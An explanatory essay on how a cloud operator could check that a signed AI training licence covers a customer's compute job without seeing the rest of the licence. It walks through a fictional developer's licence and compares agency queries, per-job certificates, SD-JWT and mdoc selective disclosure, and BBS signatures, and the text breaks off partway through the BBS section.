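# Proving That an AI Licence Covers a Training Job Without Showing the Licence

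## What the operator must check and what the developer wants to hide

An AI training licence would be a permission, signed by a public authority, for a company or institute to train AI within stated limits. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developers often rent those chips from a cloud provider. If a law required licences for large training runs, the provider would be the last party able to stop an unlicensed run before it began. It would have to check that a valid licence covers each customer's job.

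Checking a licence reduces the developer's privacy. A licence detailed enough to limit a training run may contain the developer's identity, compute budget and plans for the model, and the operator needs only part of this information. Cryptographers have developed ways to prove facts about a signed document without revealing the rest of it, mostly for identity documents. How well these methods would work for AI licences depends on what each one leaks, how mature it is, and whether an auditor could still determine afterwards which licence authorised which run.

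The licensing body reviews the developer's plans, then issues and signs the licence. The developer holds the licence and wants to train. The operator, a cloud provider or data-centre owner, checks the licence before it runs the job. Standards for digital credentials (sets of signed statements about a person or company) call these three parties the issuer, the holder and the verifier. Writers on AI treaties use similar terms for the last two. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a Prover, who develops the AI system, and a Verifier, who wants to detect violations. It assumes that the Prover would break a rule only if it could still appear to comply. A dishonest developer facing a licence check would behave in much the same way. Shavit's Verifier is a government or an international inspectorate, whereas the operator checking a licence in the cloud is a private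 company with commercial interests of its own.

### Proposals for licence checks

International AI licences exist only as proposals. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) placed the international schemes for governing AI through computing power at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. Three months later, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) still compared them as proposals.

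Existing law does not require a licence to train an AI model. The EU AI Act puts extra duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations, the usual measure of training compute). In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training above a compute threshold and told cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari observes that these regimes rely on compute figures reported by the companies themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

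*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for involving the operator. Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to act as intermediaries for AI regulators, as banks do under money-laundering rules and airlines do under aviation security rules. A provider could withhold compute for a run above a threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval, and could restrict customers who lack a licence. Heim and colleagues judge identity checks on large customers likely to be feasible, and cutting off an account highly feasible, because providers already control who uses their machines. They list privacy-preserving verification protocols among the unsolved technical problems.

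The scheme also covers companies that train in their own data centres. These companies are both developer and operator, so they have no separate operator to hide the licence from, and the check is of little use unless an outside inspector repeats it.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states for the quality of their oversight, while each state's own regulators would deal with its companies. Under this plan, the licensing body would be a national agency, and an operator in one country could have to check a licence from another.

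Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four include approval by an authority before training starts, two include customer checks by compute providers, and two include licensing of developers or users. Only one, by Miotti and colleagues, has all three. Three of the eight also use "licensing" to mean a digital permit that a chip must hold to keep working. The licence discussed here belongs to a developer and covers a training run.

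Ansari notes that a developer that fails one provider's customer checks can split its work among several providers or move it to another jurisdiction. A licence check would therefore need to apply wherever large numbers of chips are for rent. Something close to a licence check is already routine for finished models. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates limiting access to identified, authorised customers as currently deployable, with permissions set for an organisation, a project or a single access key. But the platform grants those permissions itself and knows all their terms, whereas a training licence would come from a third party and contain matters that the developer had disclosed only to that party.

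### One licence and one job

Suppose that a fictional developer, Larkfield, holds the licence below. Larkfield asks an operator to run 16,384 Nvidia H100s, a common type of data-centre AI chip, for 80 days from 1 March 2027. In its job request, it declares that it will pre-train a language model at the operator's northern data centre. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of text.

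| Field | Value in the example | What the operator needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Larkfield | Proof that this customer holds the licence; the name itself only if the law demands it |
| Licensing body | A national AI licensing agency | The name, and the agency's public key for checking the signature |
| Cap | 5×10^26 FLOP | Whether the cap is large enough for this job |
| Permitted type of training | Pre-training and fine-tuning of language models | Whether the declared type is among them |
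| Model plan | Design, size, data sources, intended release | Nothing |
| Permitted sites | Three data centres, one of them the northern site | Whether this site is on the list |
| Validity dates | 1 January to 31 December 2027 | Whether they span the whole job |
| Licence number | A serial number | Whether the agency has withdrawn the licence |
| Holder's public key | A long number that belongs to Larkfield | Proof that the customer has the matching secret key |

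The operator must check that the licence is genuine and current, that this customer holds it, and that it covers this job.

A licence is genuine if the agency signed it and nobody has altered it since. To check this, the operator needs the agency's signature and must know which agency's key to use.

The operator has to check the licence's dates against all 80 days of the job, not just today's date. If the licence had run out on 31 March, it would have been valid on the first day but not for the last seven weeks. The agency may also have withdrawn the licence early, which the dates would not show.

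The operator must test possession separately, because a licence is a file that anyone can copy. The name on it does not help much, since an impostor can also give Larkfield's name. But an impostor does not have the secret key that matches the public key in the licence.

Coverage takes some arithmetic. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number formats common in training. Eighty days are about 6.9 million seconds, so the job could consume at most

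16,384 × 10^15 × 6.9×10^6 ≈ 1.1×10^26 FLOP,

a little over a fifth of the cap. A real run would use less, since chips rarely work at their peak. The operator needs the result of the comparison and not the cap itself. It also has to assume that no other job has already used up the rest of the allowance, and nothing printed on the licence can tell it so.

The model plan is in the licence for the licensing body's sake and plays no part in any of this. Shavit suggests that approval of a risky training run might depend on tighter security against theft, better access for auditors, or the developer's acceptance of later rules on the model's use. A licensing body that sets such conditions will want the licence tied to the plan it examined.

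### Why the developer would hide the rest

The operator may be a competitor of the developer. Heim and colleagues note that leading AI companies either run their own data centres or have close partnerships with large cloud groups such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A developer that rents from one of these groups and hands over its whole licence reveals the plan for its next model to a company with a stake in a rival model. Data-protection law would not help much, since rules such as the EU's GDPR protect individuals and place fewer limits on information about companies, as Heim and colleagues also note.

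The compute cap also reveals information, though less obviously than the model plan. Trager and colleagues remark that a regulator who knows how much compute went into a model, and how the model performed on benchmarks, can estimate the efficiency of the developer's algorithms without seeing them. A competitor could attempt a similar estimate from the cap, but it would be rougher because the cap is only an upper limit and the developer may use far less compute.

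States have similar reasons for secrecy. Trager and colleagues warn that some governments might use an international monitoring body to learn what rival countries' best companies can do, that its staff could pick up technical secrets, and that hackers could copy its records. A foreign operator that collects licences would raise the same worries. The list of permitted sites may matter more to a government than to the company. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the exact location of chips as sensitive for armed forces that depend on them, and possibly much less so for businesses.

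Harack and colleagues call the underlying problem the transparency-security tradeoff. A state must reveal enough to show that it complies, but doing so may weaken its security. Their examples come from arms control. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the workings of his security services. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification protocol, in part because inspectors would have had to gather information on the civilian biotechnology industry, perhaps including its trade secrets.

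On their account, the severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the check reveals beyond the point at issue, and what the other side can find out by its own means. They suggest that a check revealing only compliance might involve no tradeoff at all. Larkfield gains nothing by hiding the size of this job, because the operator will see 16,384 of its own chips at work for 80 days. It can still protect the model plan, the two other sites, and the unused four-fifths of its cap, which is a sign of larger runs to come.

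*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, above all models, data and code, from unauthorised access and especially theft. A licence does not directly contain models, data or code, though its model plan comes close. The cap and the dates are ordinary business secrets, so the case for protecting them with elaborate cryptography is weaker.

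An operator could use simpler remedies, like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency faced the same difficulty with secret intelligence from member states, so it had staff sign non-disclosure agreements, let only a few people see the material and punished leaks. Trager and colleagues think such procedures help but do not fully solve the problem. One reason, given by Harack (2026) in *AI Verification*, is that people remember what they have seen, whereas both sides can inspect a computer program in advance and confirm that it keeps and transmits nothing beyond the result.

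Larkfield's name is the hardest field to justify hiding. Customer checks like those Ansari describes would require the operator to establish who owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for, so the operator would know that Larkfield is its customer even if the licence hid the name. Heim and colleagues also want records that can link a harmful model to the people responsible, which gives auditors their own reason to want the name. Hiding it could still make sense where the law lets an agency vouch for the customer in the operator's place.

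### The cryptographic ideas involved

A *hash* is a short string that a computer calculates from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and there is no known practical way to find two files with the same hash. If someone edits the cap in Larkfield's licence from 5×10^26 to 6×10^26, the hash no longer matches the original.

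A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys, one that the agency keeps secret and one that it publishes. The agency calculates the hash of the licence and combines it with the secret key to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. To check it, the operator has to recalculate the hash, which requires every character of the licence. If Larkfield blacks out the model plan, the hash changes and the check fails. With an ordinary signature on the whole document, the developer therefore has to show all of it or prove nothing. Methods for *selective disclosure* avoid this by letting the developer hide some fields while the operator can still check the signature.

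The operator also uses a signature to check that the customer is the licence holder. It sends the customer a new random number, which the customer signs with its secret key. The operator then checks the signature against the public key in the licence. A thief with a copy of the licence cannot sign the number without the secret key, and a recorded signature will not work again because the number is different each time.

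A *commitment* fixes a value without revealing it. Larkfield could choose a long random number r and give the operator the hash C = H(v, r), where v is its cap. Later it can reveal v and r, and the operator can confirm that they produce C. Larkfield cannot substitute another cap, because finding a second pair with the same hash is infeasible. The random number is needed because caps are likely to be round figures, and without r the operator could hash 1×10^26, 2×10^26 and so on until one matched.

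Another kind of commitment, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, has the form C = g^v · h^r, where g and h are public elements of a suitable group. Multiplying two of these commitments adds their exponents, so the product is a commitment to the sum of the two hidden values. This makes it possible to add numbers without revealing them.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For Larkfield the statement might be: "I hold a licence that the agency signed, its dates span 1 March to 19 May 2027, its cap is at least 1.1×10^26 FLOP, and it permits this type of training at this site." The part about the cap needs a *predicate proof*, which shows that a hidden value meets a condition. The operator still sees the statement itself, so it learns that the cap is at least 1.1×10^26 FLOP. Proofs about training have the same limit. *A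 Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that they can keep the data and the model private but still reveal the training procedure, often itself a trade secret, through the information the checker needs.

*Soundness* protects the operator by ensuring that nobody can make a convincing proof of a false statement, except with a probability too small to matter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a working proof system in which a developer who swaps in a forbidden training sample or skips a step fails the check. In a licence proof, soundness covers only the statement about the licence. Larkfield could prove that its licence covers the declared job and then run a different one, and the operator could notice only by watching its own machines.

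AI researchers have so far used zero-knowledge proofs for purposes other than licensing. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts the existing systems into proofs that a model produced a given output, proofs that training followed a given procedure, and proofs of some property of the training, such as the privacy of the data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer might show that none of its training runs passed a FLOP threshold, by accounting privately for all the work its data centres had done. These proofs concern what happened on the chips, not whether the developer had permission to train. The nearest use of selective disclosure is in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, where a developer can reveal rough totals about its data without showing which examples it used. There appears to be no published design for a selective-disclosure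 AI licence. Methods from digital identity could supply one, but their application to an AI licence is hypothetical.

*Unlinkability* means that nobody can tell that two presentations come from the same licence, where a presentation is whatever the developer sends the operator as proof. Suppose Larkfield runs a second job with a different operator. If both operators see the licence number or the public key, they can compare records and learn that one developer is behind both jobs and how it divides its budget. The agency's signature would also link the jobs, because no other licence has the same one. An unlinkable method must therefore hide the signature as well, or make it look different each time. Even then, the operators can link the jobs if Larkfield signs both rental contracts in its own name.

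## Methods that use only ordinary signatures

An ordinary signature covers a whole document, so Larkfield cannot black out the fields it wants to hide without invalidating the signature. The agency can instead sign a shorter document each time Larkfield needs to prove something, or sign the licence once in a form that lets Larkfield leave fields out. Both approaches use only the kinds of signatures and hashes that web browsers already rely on.

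### Asking the licensing body

In the simplest check, the licence stays with the agency. Larkfield signs its job request with its secret key and gives the signed request and the licence number to the operator. The operator adds a fresh random number and sends everything to the agency. The agency looks up the licence, checks Larkfield's signature against the public key on file, and compares the request with the licence's cap, dates, permitted types of training and permitted sites. It then signs a reply containing "yes" or "no", the hash of the job request, the operator's random number and the time.

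The operator checks the agency's signature and recalculates the hash. The hash ties the reply to one request, so Larkfield cannot get a yes for 1,000 chips and use it for 16,384. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old reply after the agency has withdrawn the licence.

Many web logins already work like this. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) describes how a login server sends a website a signed statement about a user and chooses at that moment which facts to include. A yes/no reply includes only one fact. The International Organization for Standardization's standard for mobile driving licences (ISO, 2021) also has a "server retrieval" route, in which the party checking the licence fetches data from the issuing authority.

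If the operator asks only about real jobs, it learns a licence number and a one-word answer. If it could also ask about imaginary jobs, it could work out the cap. If it knew that the cap was between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, each question could halve the remaining range (on a logarithmic scale), and nine questions would fix the cap to within one per cent. The agency can prevent this by answering only requests that Larkfield has signed. It should also refuse without giving reasons, since "exceeds the cap" would reveal something about the cap. Operators can still link Larkfield's jobs through the licence number, unless the agency gives Larkfield a new reference number for each job.

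The agency learns far more. It already has the model plan, and the queries also reveal which operator Larkfield rents from, when it trains and on how many chips, even for jobs that later fall through. This also lets the agency keep a running total and refuse a job that would take Larkfield past its cap. An operator who sees only the licence could not do this. A withdrawal also takes effect at the next query.

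If the agency's server is down, no licensed job can start. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 16,384 idle chips would cost Larkfield about $790,000 a day. Lawmakers would have to decide whether operators may start jobs without the server's answer. If operators may, an unlicensed developer gains from knocking the server offline.

This method is riskiest for a developer that distrusts the agency, because the agency can block any single job. The operator may also object if the licence comes from another country, since each query reveals to a foreign government how much capacity the operator is renting out, and where. A national regulator dealing with its own cloud companies would probably face fewer such objections.

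### Signing a certificate for one job

Larkfield could instead go to the agency before it goes to the operator. It describes the job, and the agency checks it against the licence and signs a narrow certificate:

> The holder of public key K may pre-train a language model at this operator's northern data centre, using at most 1.2×10^26 FLOP, between 1 March and 31 May 2027.

The compute limit leaves a small margin over the job's theoretical maximum of 1.13×10^26 FLOP, and the dates leave twelve days for breakdowns. Larkfield gives the certificate to the operator, which checks the agency's signature, compares the certificate with the job request, and asks Larkfield to sign a random number with the secret key that matches K. Because the certificate names one operator, Larkfield cannot use it with any other operator.

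This hides the licence from the operator very well. The certificate omits the cap, the model plan and the other two sites, and the operator already knew the rest from its contract with Larkfield. If Larkfield uses a new key for each certificate, two operators that compare certificates will find different keys and different signatures. The weakness is again that the agency learns nearly as much as it does with the query. Giving the agency only a salted hash of the operator's name (a hash of the name together with a random number) would not conceal Larkfield's choice of operator, because the licence restricts Larkfield to three sites and the agency cannot check the site without finding out who runs it.

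An outage matters much less here. Larkfield can collect its certificate in January, when it signs the rental contract, and in March the operator needs only the agency's public key. Withdrawal is slower, though, because once the agency has signed, it cannot stop the job unless operators also check for withdrawn certificates. The agency could issue certificates that last four weeks, so that an 80-day run needs three, but then an outage during the run could halt the job.

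The agency also has to handle every job and every change of plan. That is a small burden for a few large pre-training runs a year, but Larkfield's licence also covers fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model, which a developer may do constantly. Issuing one certificate for a block of work, such as 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning at one operator over three months, would keep the number of certificates down.

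### A licence with separately revealable fields

The agency could stay out of individual jobs if Larkfield could show some fields of the licence and withhold others. Two formats for digital identity documents allow this in nearly the same way. One is SD-JWT (Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens), which Fett and his co-authors specify in RFC 9901, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in November 2025. The other is mdoc, the format of ISO's mobile driving licence. *SoK* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026), a survey of cryptographic methods that could make digital identity wallets more private, reports that current proposals for such wallets use classic signatures like the ones in these formats.

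To issue an SD-JWT, the agency takes each field that Larkfield may want to hide and adds a salt, a long random number. It hashes the salt, the field's name and its value together:

hash = H(salt, name, value).

In an example from Fett and colleagues, the salt `_26bc4LT-ac6q2KI6cBW5es`, the name `family_name` and the value `Möbius` give the hash `X9yH0Ajrdm1Oij4tWso9UzzKJvPoDxwmuEcO3XAdRC0`. For Larkfield's licence, the agency might produce the rows below, with invented salts and hashes cut to four characters.

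| Field | Salt | Value | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | kP3v… | Larkfield | 7Qd1… |
| Cap | 9sXe… | 5×10^26 FLOP | Bm4T… |
| Permitted type | Zr0a… | Pre-training and fine-tuning of language models | u8Kc… |
| Model plan | fW6n… | Design, size, data sources, intended release | 2HyR… |
| Site 1 | Lt5g… | Northern data centre | eJ9w… |
| Site 2 | d1Ub… | Second data centre | Xo3p… |
| Site 3 | Y7mq… | Third data centre | 5VzN… |

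The agency sorts the hashes, so that their order gives no hint of which field is which, and signs this document:

```
Licensing body:   National AI licensing agency
Valid:            1 January to 31 December 2027
Licence number:   (serial number)
Holder's key:     (Larkfield's public key)
Hashes:           2HyR… 5VzN… 7Qd1… Bm4T… eJ9w… u8Kc… Xo3p…
```

The fields at the top stay readable. Fett and colleagues forbid issuers from hiding any field that a verifier needs to judge whether the document is valid, such as the issuer, the start and end dates and the holder's key. The licence number stays visible here because the operator needs it to check whether the licence has been withdrawn. The agency sends Larkfield the signed document and all seven rows, and nobody else receives the salts.

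To show that its licence permits this type of training at this site, Larkfield sends the operator the signed document and two of the rows, the permitted type and site 1. It also signs a short message with its secret key. The operator then

1. checks the agency's signature on the document;
2. hashes each row it received and looks for the result in the signed list;
3. checks that the dates span the whole job;
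4. checks Larkfield's signature on the message against the public key in the document.

For site 1, the second step is to compute H(Lt5g…, Site 1, Northern data centre) = eJ9w…, which is in the list. If Larkfield had written in the name of a site that the agency never approved, the hash would be different, so the operator would not find it in the list and would have to reject the whole presentation. Fett and colleagues warn about verifiers that read the revealed values without hashing them and so accept whatever the holder types.

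The salt, like the random number in a commitment, stops the operator from guessing a hidden value and checking the guess against the list. MATTR, which sells digital-credential software, gives the example of nationality, which would be easy to guess without a salt because it is one of a small set of two-letter codes. Fett and colleagues recommend at least 128 random bits for each salt, which makes trying every possible salt infeasible, and require a new salt for every field.

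The way a value is written also matters, because 5×10^26 and 500×10^24 are the same number but have different hashes. SD-JWT avoids this problem by having the holder pass on the exact string that the agency hashed. The operator hashes that string before reading the number in it.

Larkfield's message contains the operator's random number, the time, the name of the intended recipient and a hash of everything else Larkfield sent. Without this message, the operator or a thief could present the licence to a second operator as their own. The hash also prevents anyone from adding or removing rows in transit. The message is optional in SD-JWT, so an operator must decide beforehand to require it. If the operator checked the message only when one arrived, a thief could leave it out.

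The mdoc format has the same structure in a compact binary encoding. *ISO 18013-5 Aadhaar mDoc Specs*, from UIDAI, the authority that runs India's national identity system, gives each field a number, a salt, a name and a value. The issuer hashes each field with SHA-256, also the SD-JWT default, and signs a file containing the hashes, called the Mobile Security Object. The holder's device then proves that it has the matching secret key, which MATTR describes as locked to the device's hardware. A company's equivalent would be a key in a secure module in its own data centre.

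A data model sets out what a licence should contain, which neither format does. One example is the Verifiable Credentials Data Model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web standards body. It supplies common names for the parts of a credential, including the issuer, the subject and the claims about the subject. *Compact and Selective Disclosure for Verifiable Credentials* (Buldini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) names it as one of the two most prominent data models, alongside one built on SD-JWT itself.

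A credential can follow the W3C model and be signed as an SD-JWT. Fett and colleagues give the example of a vaccination certificate with 14 hideable fields, of which the holder reveals four: the vaccine's code and name, the dose number and the date. An mdoc organises fields in its own way. Whichever model a licensing body chose, someone would still have to define the fields that matter for AI, including how to count FLOP towards a cap.

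With a licence in either format, the agency learns nothing about a job unless the operator tells it. The operator can check the signature during an agency outage because it needs only the agency's public key, although it may still want recent news of withdrawals. Either format suits a developer that distrusts the agency's discretion better than a query or a per-job certificate does. None of these methods helps an operator that suspects the agency of signing false licences, because they all rely on the agency's signature.

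### What salted hashes give away

The example above left out the cap, which a licence check needs. A hash doesn't reveal the size of the number behind it, so an operator looking at Bm4T… cannot tell whether it stands for 10^20 or 10^30. Larkfield can either reveal the row, which shows the exact cap of 5×10^26, or prove nothing about whether the licence is large enough for the job.

Every presentation also contains the same signature, hashes and public key, so presentations of the same licence can be linked. Fett and colleagues point out that this holds even if the holder reveals no hidden fields. Lehmann (2025) concluded that this makes selective disclosure useless, in a talk titled *EU Digital Identity & Anonymous Credentials*. The talk was about Europe's planned identity wallet, an app that every EU member state must offer its citizens by the end of 2026.

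That verdict is too strong for an AI licence. A citizen proving her age to a website may want to remain anonymous, but Larkfield's operators usually know who their customer is. Linking two presentations does not reveal the model plan from its hash, but it does let operators pool what each has seen. If Larkfield showed the cap to one operator and two of its sites to another, the two operators together would know the cap and those sites, as would a thief who stole both sets of records.

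Even the number of hashes reveals information, an objection that Buldini and colleagues raise against SD-JWT. Larkfield's licence has seven. If the agency's standard form has four hideable fields plus one for each site, the operator can subtract four and learn that Larkfield has three approved sites. A field that appears only in some licences would reveal more. Suppose the agency adds a special condition when it expects a model to have dangerous capabilities. A competitor that saw an eighth hash could then suspect that Larkfield's model was one of these, even without being able to read the condition.

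The agency's name can also be revealing. Fett and colleagues give the example of a cancer research institute that issues only one kind of credential, so holding one suggests a diagnosis. With an AI licence, a foreign operator learns from the agency's name which government licensed the developer. As a remedy, Fett and colleagues suggest that a group of issuers share one identifier, which several national agencies could do under a treaty.

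### Flags, decoys and single-use copies

The agency can deal with the hidden cap by doing the comparisons in advance. Besides the cap itself, it signs a series of yes/no flags, such as "cap at least 10^26 FLOP" and "cap at least 2×10^26 FLOP". Digital identity cards already use this idea for age. Fett and colleagues show a sample credential for a fictional German citizen with flags for being at least 12, 14, 16, 18, 21 and 65 years old. She can prove that she is at least 18 without revealing her date of birth.

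Larkfield's job needs up to 1.13×10^26 FLOP, so the flag for 10^26 is slightly too low and Larkfield has to reveal the one for 2×10^26. The operator then learns that the cap is at least 2×10^26, which is a little more than it needs to know. Closer spacing would reduce this excess, and about fifty flags, each ten per cent above the last, would cover the range from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP. Larkfield could then reveal the flag for roughly 1.2×10^26, and the operator would learn almost nothing about the cap that it couldn't infer from the job.

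Fifty more hashes add a little over two kilobytes to the licence, which is trivial for a contract of this size. The agency must include every flag in every licence, with "false" for thresholds above the cap, as the sample identity card does for the age of 65. If it left out the false ones, an operator could work out the cap by counting hashes. Closer spacing does not prevent Larkfield from using the same flag with two operators. It could show each of them a flag for 3×10^26 FLOP and train 6×10^26 in total, and neither would notice that Larkfield had passed its cap.

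Decoy hashes hide the number of fields. The agency hashes some random numbers and mixes the results into the list, where they look like any other hash. One example from Fett and colleagues has six top-level fields and four address fields, and the issuer pads each list to eight hashes. The agency could pad every licence to 64 hashes, enough for the fifty flags, the ordinary fields and some spare places, and the list would take up about three kilobytes. The developer has to accept some hashes it cannot open, and it cannot tell whether they are decoys or fields the agency has kept secret.

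Buldini and colleagues propose replacing the list with a *cryptographic accumulator*, a single short value that represents a whole set and lets the holder prove that an item belongs to it. This hides the number of fields without decoys. In their tests, presentations were 93% smaller than with SD-JWT when the holder revealed one field out of 100, and 27% smaller when it revealed all of them. The savings matter for identity wallets on small devices but hardly matter for a cloud contract, and accumulators rely on cryptography that is less widely used than plain hashes.

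To stop operators from linking presentations, the agency can issue a batch of single-use copies of the licence. Each copy has its own key, salts, licence number and signature, and Larkfield uses a new one for each operator or each job. Fett and colleagues add that issuers must round or randomise any dates and times, since an exact time of issue would make the copies linkable again. Lehmann calls batch issuance "expensive & cumbersome", and the Hasso Plattner Institute (HPI) describes it as rather costly. Both are considering a wallet for some 500 million people, where thirty copies each would require 15 billion signatures. Larkfield might need thirty copies a year, and an agency with a few dozen licence holders could sign a year's supply for all of them in seconds. The harder tasks would be protecting thirty secret keys and withdrawing thirty copies when a licence ends early.

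With so few licence holders, though, single-use copies give less privacy than they would among millions of holders. If two operators each see a licence from the same agency, valid for the same year and flagged for a very large cap, they may be able to narrow the holder down to three or four developers. Single-use copies also make it harder to catch a developer exceeding its cap, because operators who cannot tell that two copies belong to one licence cannot add up the jobs.

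The agency can still link the copies, because it made them and can recognise any that an operator sends back. Leißering, Letz and Özbay (2026) describe the protection in the European wallet as a weak form of unlinkability that depends on an honest issuer. Fett and colleagues say that no format based on salted hashes can do better, because the operator receives the issuer's actual signature and can forward it. They also note that a government issuer may have the legal power to make operators forward these signatures. A licensing body may well want that power, since it could then total each developer's compute across operators. A developer that also wants protection from the agency needs a type of signature, such as BBS, that lets it prove it has the signature without handing it over.

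## Signatures designed for hidden fields: BBS and attribute-based signatures

Bormann and Lehmann divide systems that let a holder keep its signature private into two families: signatures designed for this purpose, and general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs over the ordinary signatures that issuers already use. BBS, named after the cryptographers Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, belongs to the first family. Attribute-based signatures, which come from a separate line of research, let a licensee sign a job request under a rule such as "licensed for pre-training, at this site or anywhere in this region".

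### From Chaum to BBS

The idea dates from the mid-1980s, when the American cryptographer David Chaum proposed that people deal with each organisation under a different pseudonym and carry credentials from one pseudonym to another. He used blind signatures, in which the signer signs something without seeing it, like signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper. In 2001 Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a practical system in which a holder could show one credential any number of times, without the issuer's help, and nobody could link the showings.

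The BBS signature appeared in 2004, in two papers at the same conference. Boneh, Boyen and Shacham used it inside a group signature, which lets any member of a group sign for the group without revealing which member signed. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya described it as a standalone signature for anonymous credentials. *A Tale of BBS Credentials* (Tessaro, 2026) points out that neither paper proved it secure. In 2006, Au, Susilo and Mu proved the security of a variant, now known as BBS+, that adds an extra random number to every signature.

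Standards writers therefore began with BBS+. In 2022 a Seattle technology company asked Stefano Tessaro and Chenzhi Zhu about the security proofs, and they wondered whether the extra number was necessary. Their 2023 proof showed that it was not, and the standards writers switched to plain BBS, which cut the signature from 112 bytes to 80. The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) is now turning plain BBS into a specification. Revision 10 of *The BBS Signature Scheme* (IRTF, 2026) replaced revision 9 (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2025) in January 2026.

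### Signing several fields at once

BBS works with points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add two points, or multiply a point by a whole number by adding it to itself that many times, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. This is the *discrete logarithm problem*. BBS uses two sets of points, both of the same prime order r (a number of about 255 bits), and does all its ordinary arithmetic modulo r. It also uses a *pairing*, a function that takes one point from each set and lets a multiplier move from one to the other:

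pair(k·X, Y) = pair(X, k·Y).

The agency picks a secret random number x and publishes W = x·P₂, where P₂ is a fixed public point in the second set. The scheme also uses public points in the first set: P₁, Q, and one for each field, H₁ to H_L. A public hashing procedure generates Q and the field points, so nobody knows which multiple of one gives another.

To sign a licence, the agency

1. turns each field into a number, m₁ to m_L, usually by hashing its text;
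2. hashes its public key, the public points and a *header* into a number d, the header being a short text that every presentation will reveal;
3. adds everything up: B = P₁ + d·Q + m₁·H₁ + … + m_L·H_L;
4. hashes its secret key, the fields and d into a number e;
5. calculates A = 1/(x + e) · B.

The signature is the pair (A, e), which takes 80 bytes however many fields the licence has. BBS+ adds a term s·H₀ to B, with s chosen at random, so its signature must also include s.

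Someone who has the whole licence can recalculate B and check that

pair(A, W + e·P₂) = pair(B, P₂).

This works because W + e·P₂ equals (x + e)·P₂. The pairing lets the multiplier x + e move to A, where it cancels the division and leaves B. Changing a field changes B, and only someone who knows x can divide the new B by x + e.

In academic descriptions of BBS, the signer chooses e at random. Looker and colleagues instead have the agency calculate e by hashing, so that a poor random number generator cannot weaken the signature. Signing the same licence twice therefore produces the same signature.

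### Proving possession without showing the signature

Larkfield cannot send the operator A or e, since either one identifies the licence, or B, which depends on the hidden fields. It picks two random numbers, r₁ and r₂, and sends three disguised points instead:

D = r₂·B

Ā = r₁r₂·A

B̄ = r₁·D − e·Ā

If the signature is genuine, these definitions make B̄ equal to x·Ā. The operator does not know x, but it can check this with the agency's public key by testing whether pair(Ā, W) = pair(B̄, P₂). Larkfield picks new random numbers each time, so the three points look unrelated from one presentation to the next.

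That test is not enough. A thief could take Ā and B̄ from an intercepted presentation, multiply both by the same number, and pass. Larkfield must also prove that it knows the numbers behind the points: r₁, e, r₃ = 1/r₂, and every hidden field. They have to satisfy two equations:

B̄ = r₁·D − e·Ā

P₁ + d·Q + (sum of mᵢ·Hᵢ over the shown fields) = r₃·D − (sum of mⱼ·Hⱼ over the hidden fields)

The operator can compute the left-hand sides itself. The second equation is the formula for B with the hidden fields moved to the other side, so it ties the shown fields to the signature.

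The proof uses a technique from the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, which is easiest to follow with one secret and small numbers. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 101, and Larkfield has published the point M = 5·H and wants to prove it knows the 5. It picks a random *blind*, 71, and sends the operator T = 71·H. The operator replies with a random challenge, 12. Larkfield answers with 71 + 12 × 5 = 131, which is 30 modulo 101, and the operator checks that 30·H = T + 12·M.

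The answer 30 does not reveal the secret, because a secret of 6 with a blind of 59 would have produced the same answer. But Larkfield could not reliably answer without knowing the secret, because anyone able to answer two challenges for the same T can calculate it. For example, the answer to a challenge of 20 would be 70, and (70 − 30) / (20 − 12) = 5.

BBS runs this procedure for all the secrets at once, without a challenge from the operator. Instead, Larkfield computes the challenge as a hash of the blinded points, the three disguised points, the shown fields and d, so it cannot choose its blinds to suit a challenge it already knows. The whole proof then fits in one message.

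If Larkfield's software used the same blind in two presentations, two operators could compare the answers and calculate the hidden field, as in the sum above. Looker and colleagues require fresh, unpredictable random numbers for every proof, so in practice the licence's privacy depends on a random number generator in Larkfield's systems.

The hash can also cover a *presentation header*, which is any text the holder chooses. Larkfield would include the operator's random number, the operator's name and the hash of the job request. The presentation then works as a signature on that request by an unnamed holder of one of the agency's licences. Unlike SD-JWT, BBS needs no separate, linkable key for this.

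### Showing, hiding and committing

Basic BBS lets the holder show a field or hide it, so the cap poses the same difficulty as it did with salted hashes. Kalos and Bernstein (2026), in *Blind BBS Signatures*, add *committed disclosure*, in which the holder gives the operator a commitment to the field:

C = s·Y₀ + m·Y₁

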